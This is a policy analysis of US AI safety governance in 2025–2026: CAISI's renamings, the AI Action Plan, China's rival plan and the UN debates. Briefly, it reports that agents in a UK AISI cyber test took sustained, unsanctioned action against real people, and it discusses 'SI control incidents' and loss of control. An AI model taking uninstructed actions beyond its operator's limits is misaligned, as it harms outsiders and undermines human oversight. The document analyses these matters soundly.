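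British measurements also suggest that the gap is narrow. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. These figures cover only cybersecurity, so they do not contradict CAISI's overall estimate of eight months for DeepSeek.

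These evaluations serve American competition policy, but they also help anyone worried about dangerous models. A government in Africa or Latin America that wants to know whether a free model will help with biological weapons can read the findings. Since June 2025, however, every evaluation of a named model in NIST's list of the centre's output has been of a Chinese model, with American models used for comparison. AISI's published tests of American models date from 2024.

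That pattern helps in judging reports that the White House silenced the centre. On 26 June 2026 Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director about a Wall Street Journal report that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is not literally true, since the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after Budd's letter, and guidance and a draft for public comment in the autumn. But it tells the public almost nothing about the dangers of new American models, which are the most capable in the world.

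### Partners at home and abroad

American companies kept working with the centre. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the American and British institutes had tested ChatGPT's abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. CyberScoop reported that the partnership had grown to include attempts to break into the company's AI agents, and that the Americans' work had helped reveal two new vulnerabilities. Microsoft later announced its own agreement. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company says it wants to manage "national security and public safety risks".

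The agreement with Scale AI, which dated from AISI's last months, also survived the change of name, and it led to a study that Biden's officials could have commissioned. The agreement's first benchmark, DualChem, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government officials chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on 600 questions that had both harmless and harmful uses. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

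The United States also stayed in the international network, at least as a place for technical staff to compare methods. By the end of 2025 the members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AISI attributes the new name to "a shared commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven approaches". Washington's dislike of the word "safety" was probably another reason, though the institute does not mention it. The network met in Seoul in July 2026. That month the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and UK AISI reported that the model trailed the leading American models in cyber capabilities.

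### Cosmetic change or change of purpose?

Observers disagreed from the start about how much the renaming meant. In June 2025 FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement. A month later Carvao argued that the change marked a shift from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

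FedScoop and Carson were right about the tests. The centre still had voluntary access to American models, the same $10 million and much the same list of dangers. Washington still believed in the threat of AI-enabled bioweapons after it dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name.

Carvao was right about the purpose. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. None of them concerns a danger that Americans share with other people. AISI had also tested models for the sake of American security, but it had led an international effort as well, which officials had justified in humanity's name. Lutnick kept most of the testing and replaced that justification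 with national advantage.

Politicians who defend CAISI now do so partly on those terms. Budd praised it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He did not mention a danger to humanity. This argument can win the centre Republican support, but it gives Republicans less reason to want published tests of American models.

### The centre in late 2026

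While the tests continued, the centre's position in the government weakened. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to Budd, the order directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd mentioned no role for CAISI in this process and asked the White House to let it work alongside the NSA.

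The centre also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring attention and money to the centre, whose budget is about an eighth of the British institute's.

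In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, a Commerce Secretary can reshape the centre by announcement, as Lutnick did.

By mid-October the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its term for AI in general, and that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate. Elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability. This second renaming did not change the centre's mandate. In late November NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for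 Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed Lutnick's six tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Loss of control

Loss of control does not appear in those six tasks. They refer to hidden behaviour only as something that may exist in adversaries' systems, though American AI could also turn against its users.

The centre has nevertheless begun to work on AI incidents. In May 2026 a NIST workshop discussed how to handle them, a task that the AI Action Plan had given the agency. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote the plan's call to prepare for the possibility that AI systems fail in their slides, *AI Incident Management*. The danger became less speculative over the following months, when Britain's institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

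In October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. An action that an outsider tricks the agent into taking does not count, because someone has instructed the agent. The action need not harm anyone outside the company or involve hacking, so an unauthorised payment by an agent could qualify.

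This category is broader and milder than full loss of control, because in most such incidents the operator can still shut the agent down. But in both cases the danger comes from a system that acts against its operator's limits without any human telling it to. The centre's work now covers more than people misusing AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

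## Which dangers did the AI Action Plan keep, and who was to deal with them?

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick announced the AI Safety Institute's new name. Three of Trump's advisers signed it: Kratsios, David Sacks (AI and crypto) and Marco Rubio (national security). The plan discusses several grave dangers and assigns each to federal agencies, but presents none as a danger to humanity.

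The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win, as it did in the space race. The plan has three "pillars". The first aims to speed up innovation by removing regulations, encouraging American open-weight models, and getting companies and agencies to use AI. The second is the construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants. The third, diplomacy and security, covers exports of American AI, controls on chip sales to adversaries, and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

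*What Comes Next in AI Regulation?* (Frazier, 2025) counts 90 recommendations in the plan. Most name a lead agency, but none comes with a budget or a deadline. Trump issued three executive orders alongside the plan, none of which dealt with catastrophic risk. They were meant to speed up permits for data centres, keep "woke AI" out of federal procurement, and promote exports.

The advisers also set out three principles for the whole plan. Two repeat promises Vance had made in Paris, to put American workers first and to keep AI free of ideological bias. The third requires the government to stop "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing American technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Loss of control might count as an unforeseen risk, although many people had already predicted it by 2025.

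### Research on models that nobody fully understands

The least expected passage in the AI Action Plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence or anywhere else "where lives are at stake".

They recommended a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would cover three fields:

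- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer
- control, the search for ways to keep a system within set limits even if it tries to get around them
- adversarial robustness, the effort to make models withstand inputs that an attacker has designed to fool them

Anyone who feared loss of control would fund much the same research, but the advisers' reason was that it would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. An interpretability tool works the same way whoever funds it, so the reason may not matter much, though it could affect when the research stops. A general who wants a reliable system may be satisfied once it passes its tests, whereas someone worried about loss of control has to ask whether it behaves well only because it recognises the tests.

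### Weapons, pathogens and failures

The advisers expected the strongest models to soon create new threats to national security, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Biden's order had listed nearly the same dangers, along with models evading human control, which the advisers left out.

CAISI was to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. The advisers justified testing American models mostly by pointing to foreign ones. They reasoned that because American companies lead, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". They also repeated Lutnick's instruction to search adversaries' systems for backdoors, and added that CAISI should check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

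The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, asked how CAISI would get to test models before their release and what the government would do if it found a danger. The advisers had left both questions open. The plan relied on companies to cooperate, whereas Biden's order had at least required them to report their test results.

The strictest safety measure concerns biology. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from specialised suppliers, and AI could help a malicious customer work out what to order. The advisers wanted to require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen the sequences in each order and verify the customer's identity. They asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". They also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, so that someone turned away by one company could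 not order from another.

This rule covers only customers with federal funding, so it does not directly apply to terrorists. But a supplier that sets up screening for those customers may well screen everyone. Mowshowitz considers engineered pathogens the biggest practical danger in the near term, and he called the measures very helpful but nowhere near sufficient.

The advisers also asked agencies to prepare for AI system failures in order to limit damage to "critical services or infrastructure". NIST was to include AI in the standards and practices of computer emergency response teams, and CISA was to revise its playbooks.

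CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a line-by-line commentary from a Washington think tank, adds a political reason for such preparations. Janet Egan recalls that a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress in nuclear energy, and fears that a large AI accident could destroy public trust in the same way. Her colleague Morgan Peirce calls the proposals "welcome but insufficient". She wants government and companies to rehearse AI incidents together instead of only sharing information.

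The advisers told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST had already made similar cuts to its partners' research agreement in March. The advisers did not ask NIST to delete anything about weapons or human oversight.

### Better than the speeches

Vance did not specify in his Paris speech which safety concerns would remain. Five months later, the AI Action Plan listed weapons, cyberattacks, pathogens, system failures and the unpredictability of AI models, hardly any of which he had mentioned.

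Frazier reports that the AI safety community "generally applauded" the plan and that many of its members were pleasantly surprised. Part of his evidence is anecdotal, drawn from "numerous AI-related happy hours" in Washington, but the published reactions support his account. Mowshowitz judged the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes the research on interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. Anthropic, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, commends the same research and CAISI's testing, and asks the government to invest more in the centre.

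Anthropic also wanted the government to require developers to report publicly on their safety tests, which the advisers had not proposed. It objected that the administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, even though the plan calls for denying adversaries advanced computing power.

Mowshowitz criticizes the advisers for never mentioning existential risk, loss of control, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, a commentary from the conservative think tank AEI, calls the plan "conspicuously silent" on the last two and raises the concern that machines could one day outthink their creators. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled that Sacks himself had spoken of AI as a "potential successor species". If so, at least one of the signatories left out the argument for existential risk despite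 knowing it well.

Mowshowitz thinks the drafters were preparing for artificial general intelligence as best they could without admitting it. This is possible, but his only evidence is the proposals themselves. They fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that officials who want the armed forces to rely on AI have reason enough to pay for research into why it fails.

It was unclear whether agencies could carry out the proposals. Frazier notes that NIST had to revise its risk framework, evaluate Chinese models and write standards for high-security data centres after losing many of its staff. A House proposal included a 2.5 percent budget cut for its parent, the Commerce Department. The plan was stronger on technical safety than Vance's speech had suggested it would be, but agencies had yet to carry out much of what it proposed.

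### What the advisers wanted from other countries

The plan's section on international institutions is titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The advisers name six such bodies: the United Nations, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications standards), and ICANN (the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names). They say that too many of these bodies' efforts on AI have advocated "burdensome regulations", promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values through vague "codes of conduct", or been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

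Only the complaint about surveillance standards concerns China, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. The other complaints are about regulation and culture and are directed at America's allies, much like those Vance had made in Paris.

The AI Action Plan is milder in its instructions to officials than in its complaints. It directs the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in international bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It does not tell anyone to leave or boycott a body, and it supports "like-minded nations working together". Kratsios presented the plan to the UN Security Council two months later.

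Michael Depp of CNAS saw "less of a policy shift than a rhetorical doubling down". He argued that the United States had long been sceptical of enforceable UN rules for AI, and had itself proposed vague codes of conduct, such as its declaration on military AI. He is right about binding rules, which the Biden administration had avoided in both the Bletchley Declaration and the General Assembly resolution. But only seven months earlier, Blinken had asked the Security Council to help "eventually enforce" norms on AI. The purpose of diplomacy had also changed, because Biden's officials went to international bodies partly to reduce the dangers of AI, but safety is not among the three aims the advisers gave their diplomats.

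Mowshowitz found this omission odd in a plan about winning a race. A country in a race has a reason to take fewer precautions at home, since they slow it down but not its rivals. An international standard slows every country, so each can take precautions without falling behind. By the advisers' own reasoning, then, the United States could pursue safety through international bodies with the least competitive disadvantage. This holds only if rivals would keep to the standard, which the advisers may have doubted but did not discuss.

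The advisers had more to say about selling American AI abroad. Under the export programme, the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software, applications and standards. The State Department and several federal trade and lending agencies would then help the chosen groups make deals abroad. The packages would be open to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The advisers warned that without these packages, allies would turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them.

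Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS welcomed the programme, because Huawei had won 4G and 5G contracts by bundling equipment with financing and support. Mowshowitz called the idea confused, since American chips can run foreign models and American models can run on foreign chips. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the programme would tie other countries into lasting dependence. Few could easily refuse, because the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance.

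The advisers also wanted Washington to penalise allies that sold adversaries what American companies could not, either with "secondary tariffs" or with a rule that lets it restrict foreign goods made with American technology. They sought agreements on such controls among smaller groups of countries, to avoid relying solely on "multilateral treaty bodies". So they were willing to organise international action on AI, and even to compel it, when the purpose was to keep chips from China.

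### Six passages and three questions

The table breaks six passages of the plan down into the three parts of a frame.

| Passage | What is the danger? | Who is threatened? | Who should act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Models whose behaviour nobody can explain or predict | People whose lives depend on AI, mainly in defence | DARPA, CAISI, National Science Foundation |
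| Frontier model evaluations | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, security flaws | The United States | CAISI, other agencies, developers |
| Biosecurity | Malicious actors who make pathogens | Nobody named | Federal agencies, research institutions, DNA suppliers; later, allies |
| Incident response | AI systems that fail | Critical services and infrastructure | NIST, CISA, other agencies, industry |
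| International bodies | Heavy regulation, cultural agendas, Chinese influence | American innovation and values | State and Commerce Departments |
| AI exports | Dependence on rivals' technology | Allies, and America's lead | Commerce Department, trade agencies, companies |

None of these passages describes a threat to humanity, and the word "humanity" does not appear anywhere in the plan. Including other passages would not change this finding. Those on jobs are about American workers, and the one on deepfakes is about people in American courts.

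The biosecurity passage comes closest to the global framing. The advisers do not say who would be harmed, and a pathogen that spreads between people would not stop at the American border. They also write that it will be "essential to work with allies and partners to ensure international adoption" of screening. Chatham House says that the plan "stops short of calling for global collaboration on AI safety or security". That is true if "global" includes China, but the advisers did want other countries to adopt one safety measure, and they expected it to be an American one.

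The six rows differ least on who should act, with American agencies taking the lead in every one. Foreign governments appear as buyers, rivals, or partners who follow later. The advisers treated AI as a grave security matter, and Trump's foreword calls technological dominance "a national security imperative". In the terms of securitization theory, the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, was the nation.

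### China's plan, three days later

On 26 July the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a 13-point plan for governing AI worldwide. The English text, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), calls AI an "international public good that benefits humanity" and says that only "global solidarity" can realise its potential and keep it safe.

China's plan is nearly the opposite of the American one on who should act. It calls on governments, companies, researchers and citizens everywhere, with the UN as the "main channel". It supports the two bodies that the UN was about to create, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and calls for the International Telecommunication Union and similar organisations to develop standards. It also stresses several times that national sovereignty must be respected, so no country would have to accept rules it disliked.

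They are much vaguer about the danger. They refer to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and mention bias, data security, energy use and the "misuse and abuse" of AI. They call for AI to be controllable but do not describe what would happen if it were not, and they mention neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks. They describe AI as benefiting and serving humanity but never explicitly as a threat to it.

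Neither government's plan explicitly said that AI endangers humanity. The United States described specific dangers and assigned them to its own agencies, while China described the dangers vaguely and invited the whole world to deal with them. At Bletchley Park, both governments had endorsed a text that named a catastrophic danger and called for a common response.

The US and Chinese plans still overlap on practical safety work, including research on interpretability, tests of AI systems and preparations for emergencies. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, Mark Scott sees room to cooperate on public health data, energy grids and "apolitical standards". Interpretability and emergency response seem at least as promising, since each country would gain if the other's systems failed less often.

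Speakers at the Shanghai conference were blunter than the plan. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that AI systems that direct their own training could exceed human control. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated research academy, warned that AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Premier Li Qiang said that humanity should always control AI, and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai.

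There are reasons to doubt how much the plan would change. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, points out that the plan was issued under the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no ministry was assigned to carry it out. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concludes that Chinese policy puts development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes had no staff or budget of its own, although its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In the commentary *From innovation to deployment*, Wu (2025), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, likewise reads the plan as a programme for deploying AI across society.

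China kept to this approach. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, officials released two further plans. One, described in the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), covers data, computing power and open-source models. The other is described in CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), and its drafters again worked within the UN's Pact for the Future.

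Several of the Atlantic Council's experts thought that Washington had given China a diplomatic opening. Kenton Thibaut said that the American plan treats partners as either potential customers or "obstacles to be brought into compliance", and that the State Department was losing staff who knew the international bodies where they were supposed to counter China. Beijing had spent years building coalitions of developing countries that vote with it at the UN. Iria Puyosa expected many of these countries to find the American plan confrontational and the Chinese one closer to their needs. She added that digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America often oppose Chinese-influenced rules on data because they fear surveillance by their own governments.

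## What did the United States tell the United Nations in September 2025?

In the AI Action Plan, Trump's advisers had told American diplomats to stay in international bodies and argue for the administration's approach there. Michael Kratsios, one of those advisers, did so at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. He rejected global governance of AI and dismissed "so-called existential risk". Neither Vance in Paris nor the advisers in their July plan had mentioned existential risk.

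### The Panel and the Dialogue

Four weeks before the speech, on 26 August, the General Assembly had created an expert panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance. UN members had agreed to both in principle in September 2024, while Biden was president. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

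The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they write one report a year summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts could describe how much current models help a novice make a pathogen, but could not tell governments to ban them. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. Members must disclose conflicts of interest.

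The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and other groups discuss subjects such as safe AI systems, human oversight, open-source models and the shortage of computing power in poor countries. Two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The Dialogue comes closest to making policy in 2027, when the chairs are also to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance.

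Neither body can inspect a laboratory, set a standard, or order a state or company to do anything. They depend on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, and the Assembly can reconsider their mandates in its 2027–28 session. Military AI is outside their remit. The resolution does not mention extinction or loss of control, though the Panel could cover both under "risks".

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States could have demanded one, as it did at the same meeting for a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text, with 114 countries in favour and 19 abstaining. The United Nations' summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports statements on the AI resolution by Iraq, for the developing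 countries, and Denmark, for the European Union, but none by the United States.

So the United States was willing to stand alone that morning, but not over AI. This doesn't show that it supported the new bodies, since a government may let a resolution pass because it considers the text too weak to be worth opposing. By February 2026 its attitude had hardened, and it requested a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

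### Kratsios's speech

South Korea held the presidency of the Security Council in September and made the debate on AI its "signature event", according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi briefed the members before governments spoke.

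Kratsios spoke for less than five minutes. He began with the national interest, saying the administration had a responsibility to make sure AI benefits "all of our fellow citizens" and safeguards their liberty. He then summarised the AI Action Plan, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate.

Kratsios then turned to war, saying that AI would help soldiers and statesmen make better and faster decisions, but that improper use could "erode deterrence, create destabilizing effects, and reinforce systems of political control and social engineering". The United States would therefore hold its national security systems to the highest standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency in American law. He proposed no international rule for armed forces, and he did not repeat the principle Biden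 and Xi had agreed on ten months earlier, that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Kratsios then said, in a sentence that news reports quoted, that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". The automatic transcript has "centralized control in global governance", which would limit the objection to a central authority. But Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, and Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* both have "and", as did American diplomats when they repeated the policy in October. With that wording, Kratsios rejected global governance as well as central control. The two bodies that the Assembly had just created do not exercise central control, but "global governance" plausibly covers one of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

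Kratsios said that a flourishing future would come from free citizens, the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and independent, sovereign nations, not from bureaucratic management. This left room for governments to work together if each kept its own authority. The day before, Trump had proposed an international effort that would use AI to counter biological weapons.

Kratsios also argued that too much regulation slows innovation, encourages centralization and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He did not explain how. He may have meant that heavy rules leave AI in the hands of a few governments and large companies, which can then abuse it. Vance had made part of that argument in Paris, when he warned that safety rules can protect incumbents. Bengio also listed concentration of power among the main risks of AI, but he expected it to come from the strategic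 advantage that very capable models give their owners. Choi blamed it on the cost of building ever larger models, which only a handful of companies in a few countries can afford.

### "So-called existential risk"

Kratsios then attacked "ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk". He called them "dangers to progress" and obstacles to using AI responsibly.

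Of the four American acts in 2025 that broke with the global AI safety framing, this speech is the only one that openly disparages the idea of existential risk. "So-called" implies that the danger is not real. Still, Kratsios did not say that AI could never cause human extinction or escape human control, and he offered no evidence on either question. "Fixation" criticizes people for worrying obsessively, which they can do even about a real danger.

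The three items on his list also have little in common. Social equity is a goal, climate catastrophism is an attitude toward a problem, and existential risk is the possibility of an event. Grouping them made existential risk sound like another progressive cause, which is a way to dismiss it without discussing whether the risk is real.

CSIS concludes that the administration was sceptical of "existential, large-scale risks" that would justify global rules. "Existential" fits the speech better than "large-scale", because Kratsios had just warned of conquest with the help of AI, which would be a large-scale disaster. He had also signed the AI Action Plan, which includes warnings about weapons of mass destruction and an admission that frontier models are poorly understood. This lack of understanding is one of the main reasons people give for fearing loss of control.

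He ended by saying that the United States would make its AI the "global gold standard" and help allies and trade partners build "their own sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology". It would do this through the export programme and "dealmaking and diplomacy", and he called on the other members of the Council to do the same. Most of them would find this hard, since few countries have an AI industry to export.

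The speech pleased conservatives who distrust the UN. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for telling the Council that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI. The UN had no power to do that, because the Panel can only issue reports, the Dialogue is only a forum for discussion, and the United States could veto any Security Council resolution that would bind it.

### Danger and authority

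Before Kratsios spoke, Bengio had argued to the Council that existential risk should be taken seriously. He said that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. Scientists still did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions and not harm people, he said. If capabilities kept growing without a solution, humans could permanently lose control of AI, "putting humanity as a whole at risk". He asked governments to plan for this even if the probability was small.

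Kratsios thanked Bengio for his briefing. He did not deny that the trends would continue or claim that researchers would learn to control the systems in time, the two ways a critic could dispute this argument.

The two men also disagreed about how to protect sovereignty. Kratsios wanted to protect it from international bodies. Bengio warned governments not to cede their "collective human and national sovereignty" to companies or the models they deploy, and he saw international agreements as a way to keep it. He conceded that countries may not trust each other, so he asked for more research on technology to verify that each was keeping its promises, as inspectors do with nuclear weapons. He did not ask the Council to take charge of AI, but he mentioned a call for international "red lines" that he and some 200 others had backed that week.

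The governments held different combinations of views on the danger and on the UN. The table gives the positions of eight speakers. Guatemala's comes from the United Nations' *(resumed) Open debate of the Security Council*, the transcript of a later session of the same meeting.

| Speaker | Gravest danger named | Role for the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Irreversible loss of control | Unspecified; wants verifiable agreements |
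| António Guterres | Weapons that kill without human control | A treaty to ban them; the Panel and the Dialogue |
| South Korea | The downfall of humanity | New collective responses, led by the Security Council |
| Guatemala | AI that improves or copies itself, or helps make weapons of mass destruction | Red lines, which the Security Council could set |
| Britain | New chemical and biological weapons; unintended escalation | Safeguards for military AI, based on international law |
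| China | An arms race and misuse that could lead to disasters | Central |
| Russia | An AI race that endangers humanity's future | Coordination, but outside the Security Council |
| United States | Weaker deterrence, tyranny and conquest | No control or governance |

Lee came closest to the global AI safety framing of 2023. Borrowing an image from Geoffrey Hinton, he compared today's AI to a tiger cub that might grow into a companion or a predator "that devours us". If AI led to humanity's downfall, he said, the cause would probably be a failure to establish common global norms. Yet he thought it unrealistic to try to reverse technical progress, and he accepted that states would compete, advising them to "compete for national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind".

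Guatemala builds no frontier models, but its foreign minister made the most specific proposal. He suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI that threatens international peace, such as recursive self-improvement (an AI system building a better version of itself), autonomous replication, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Biden's 2023 executive order had required companies to report tests for self-replication.

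Russia's position is the most useful for understanding the American one. Its representative said that a race to outpace rivals with a "still unknown and uncontrolled technology" could, like the arms race, pose "an existential risk to humanity's future". But he found it hard to see how AI in general fell within the Council's mandate, and complained that Western states were overrepresented among its 15 members. He preferred forums open to every country, such as the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, and said his doubts about the Council did not extend to the UN as a whole. Russia welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue.

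His preference also suited Russia, because the expert group and the other disarmament forum he recommended were unlikely to constrain Russian weapons soon. By his own account, they had not yet agreed on basic terminology. But the position is coherent, and Kratsios could have taken a similar one. He could have said that AI might endanger humanity and that the UN was the wrong body to deal with it, instead of belittling the risk.

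China supported the UN's role but did not describe existential risk in any detail. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, wanted the UN to play "a central role in global AI governance" and called the Security Council's role indispensable. He said that AI must remain under human control, and warned against misuse by terrorists and weapons that operate without human intervention. He also condemned technological barriers, "high fences around a small yard" and the overuse of national security as a justification. CSIS reads this as clearly referring to American export controls, and argues that rules made by international consensus would dilute American influence. China therefore had a commercial and strategic interest in UN authority, whatever it believed about existential risk.

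David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, was closer to Bengio on what AI might soon be able to do. He said that "super intelligence" was approaching and would be able to coordinate and "act on our behalf", but he did not raise the possibility that it might stop doing so. The dangers he listed were new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation, miscalculation and unintended escalation. He proposed "resilience" in response, and his main examples were the British AI Security Institute and Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which has its secretariat in Britain. He welcomed the Secretary-General's report on military AI but did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue.

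Guterres had the strongest institutional interest in a large role for the UN. His best-known line, "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", was about the use of force, though out of context it sounds like a warning about extinction. He called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for humans to keep every decision about nuclear weapons. He also demanded regulation, protection against disinformation in conflicts, and more AI capacity in poor countries.

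Most governments in the opening session talked about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, false information and unequal access to technology far more than about extinction. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa refused to become "a lab rat" for military AI. A few leaders did raise existential risk. Slovenia's president called AI both an existential threat and a great opportunity, and in the later session the Belarusian foreign minister quoted President Alexander Lukashenko as saying that self-teaching AI could doom humankind. When Kratsios attacked talk of existential risk, he was answering a minority of the speakers. He did not respond to the much more common demand that a human should decide whether a weapon kills.

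The governments that spoke of existential risk might not have accepted limits on their own AI. Speeches to the Council are not binding, and Belarus and Russia are unlikely to put humanity's interests first. But the debate shows that a government's view of the danger did not determine its view of the UN. Russia and South Korea disagreed about the Council even though both warned of a threat to humanity. China and the United States, which both avoided describing AI that way, disagreed about almost everything else.

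### An empty seat the next day

The General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September. According to a 2024 UN report, cited in UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, and only seven, all developed countries, belonged to every one. Guterres said every country would now have "a seat at the table of AI".

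CSIS reports that the United States was absent from the launch, though Microsoft and Meta both took part. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, talked about closing the gap in AI capacity between countries and about private investment in infrastructure. Meta also wanted companies and governments to work together, but sided with the White House and encouraged other countries to follow the AI Action Plan. China's representatives said that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

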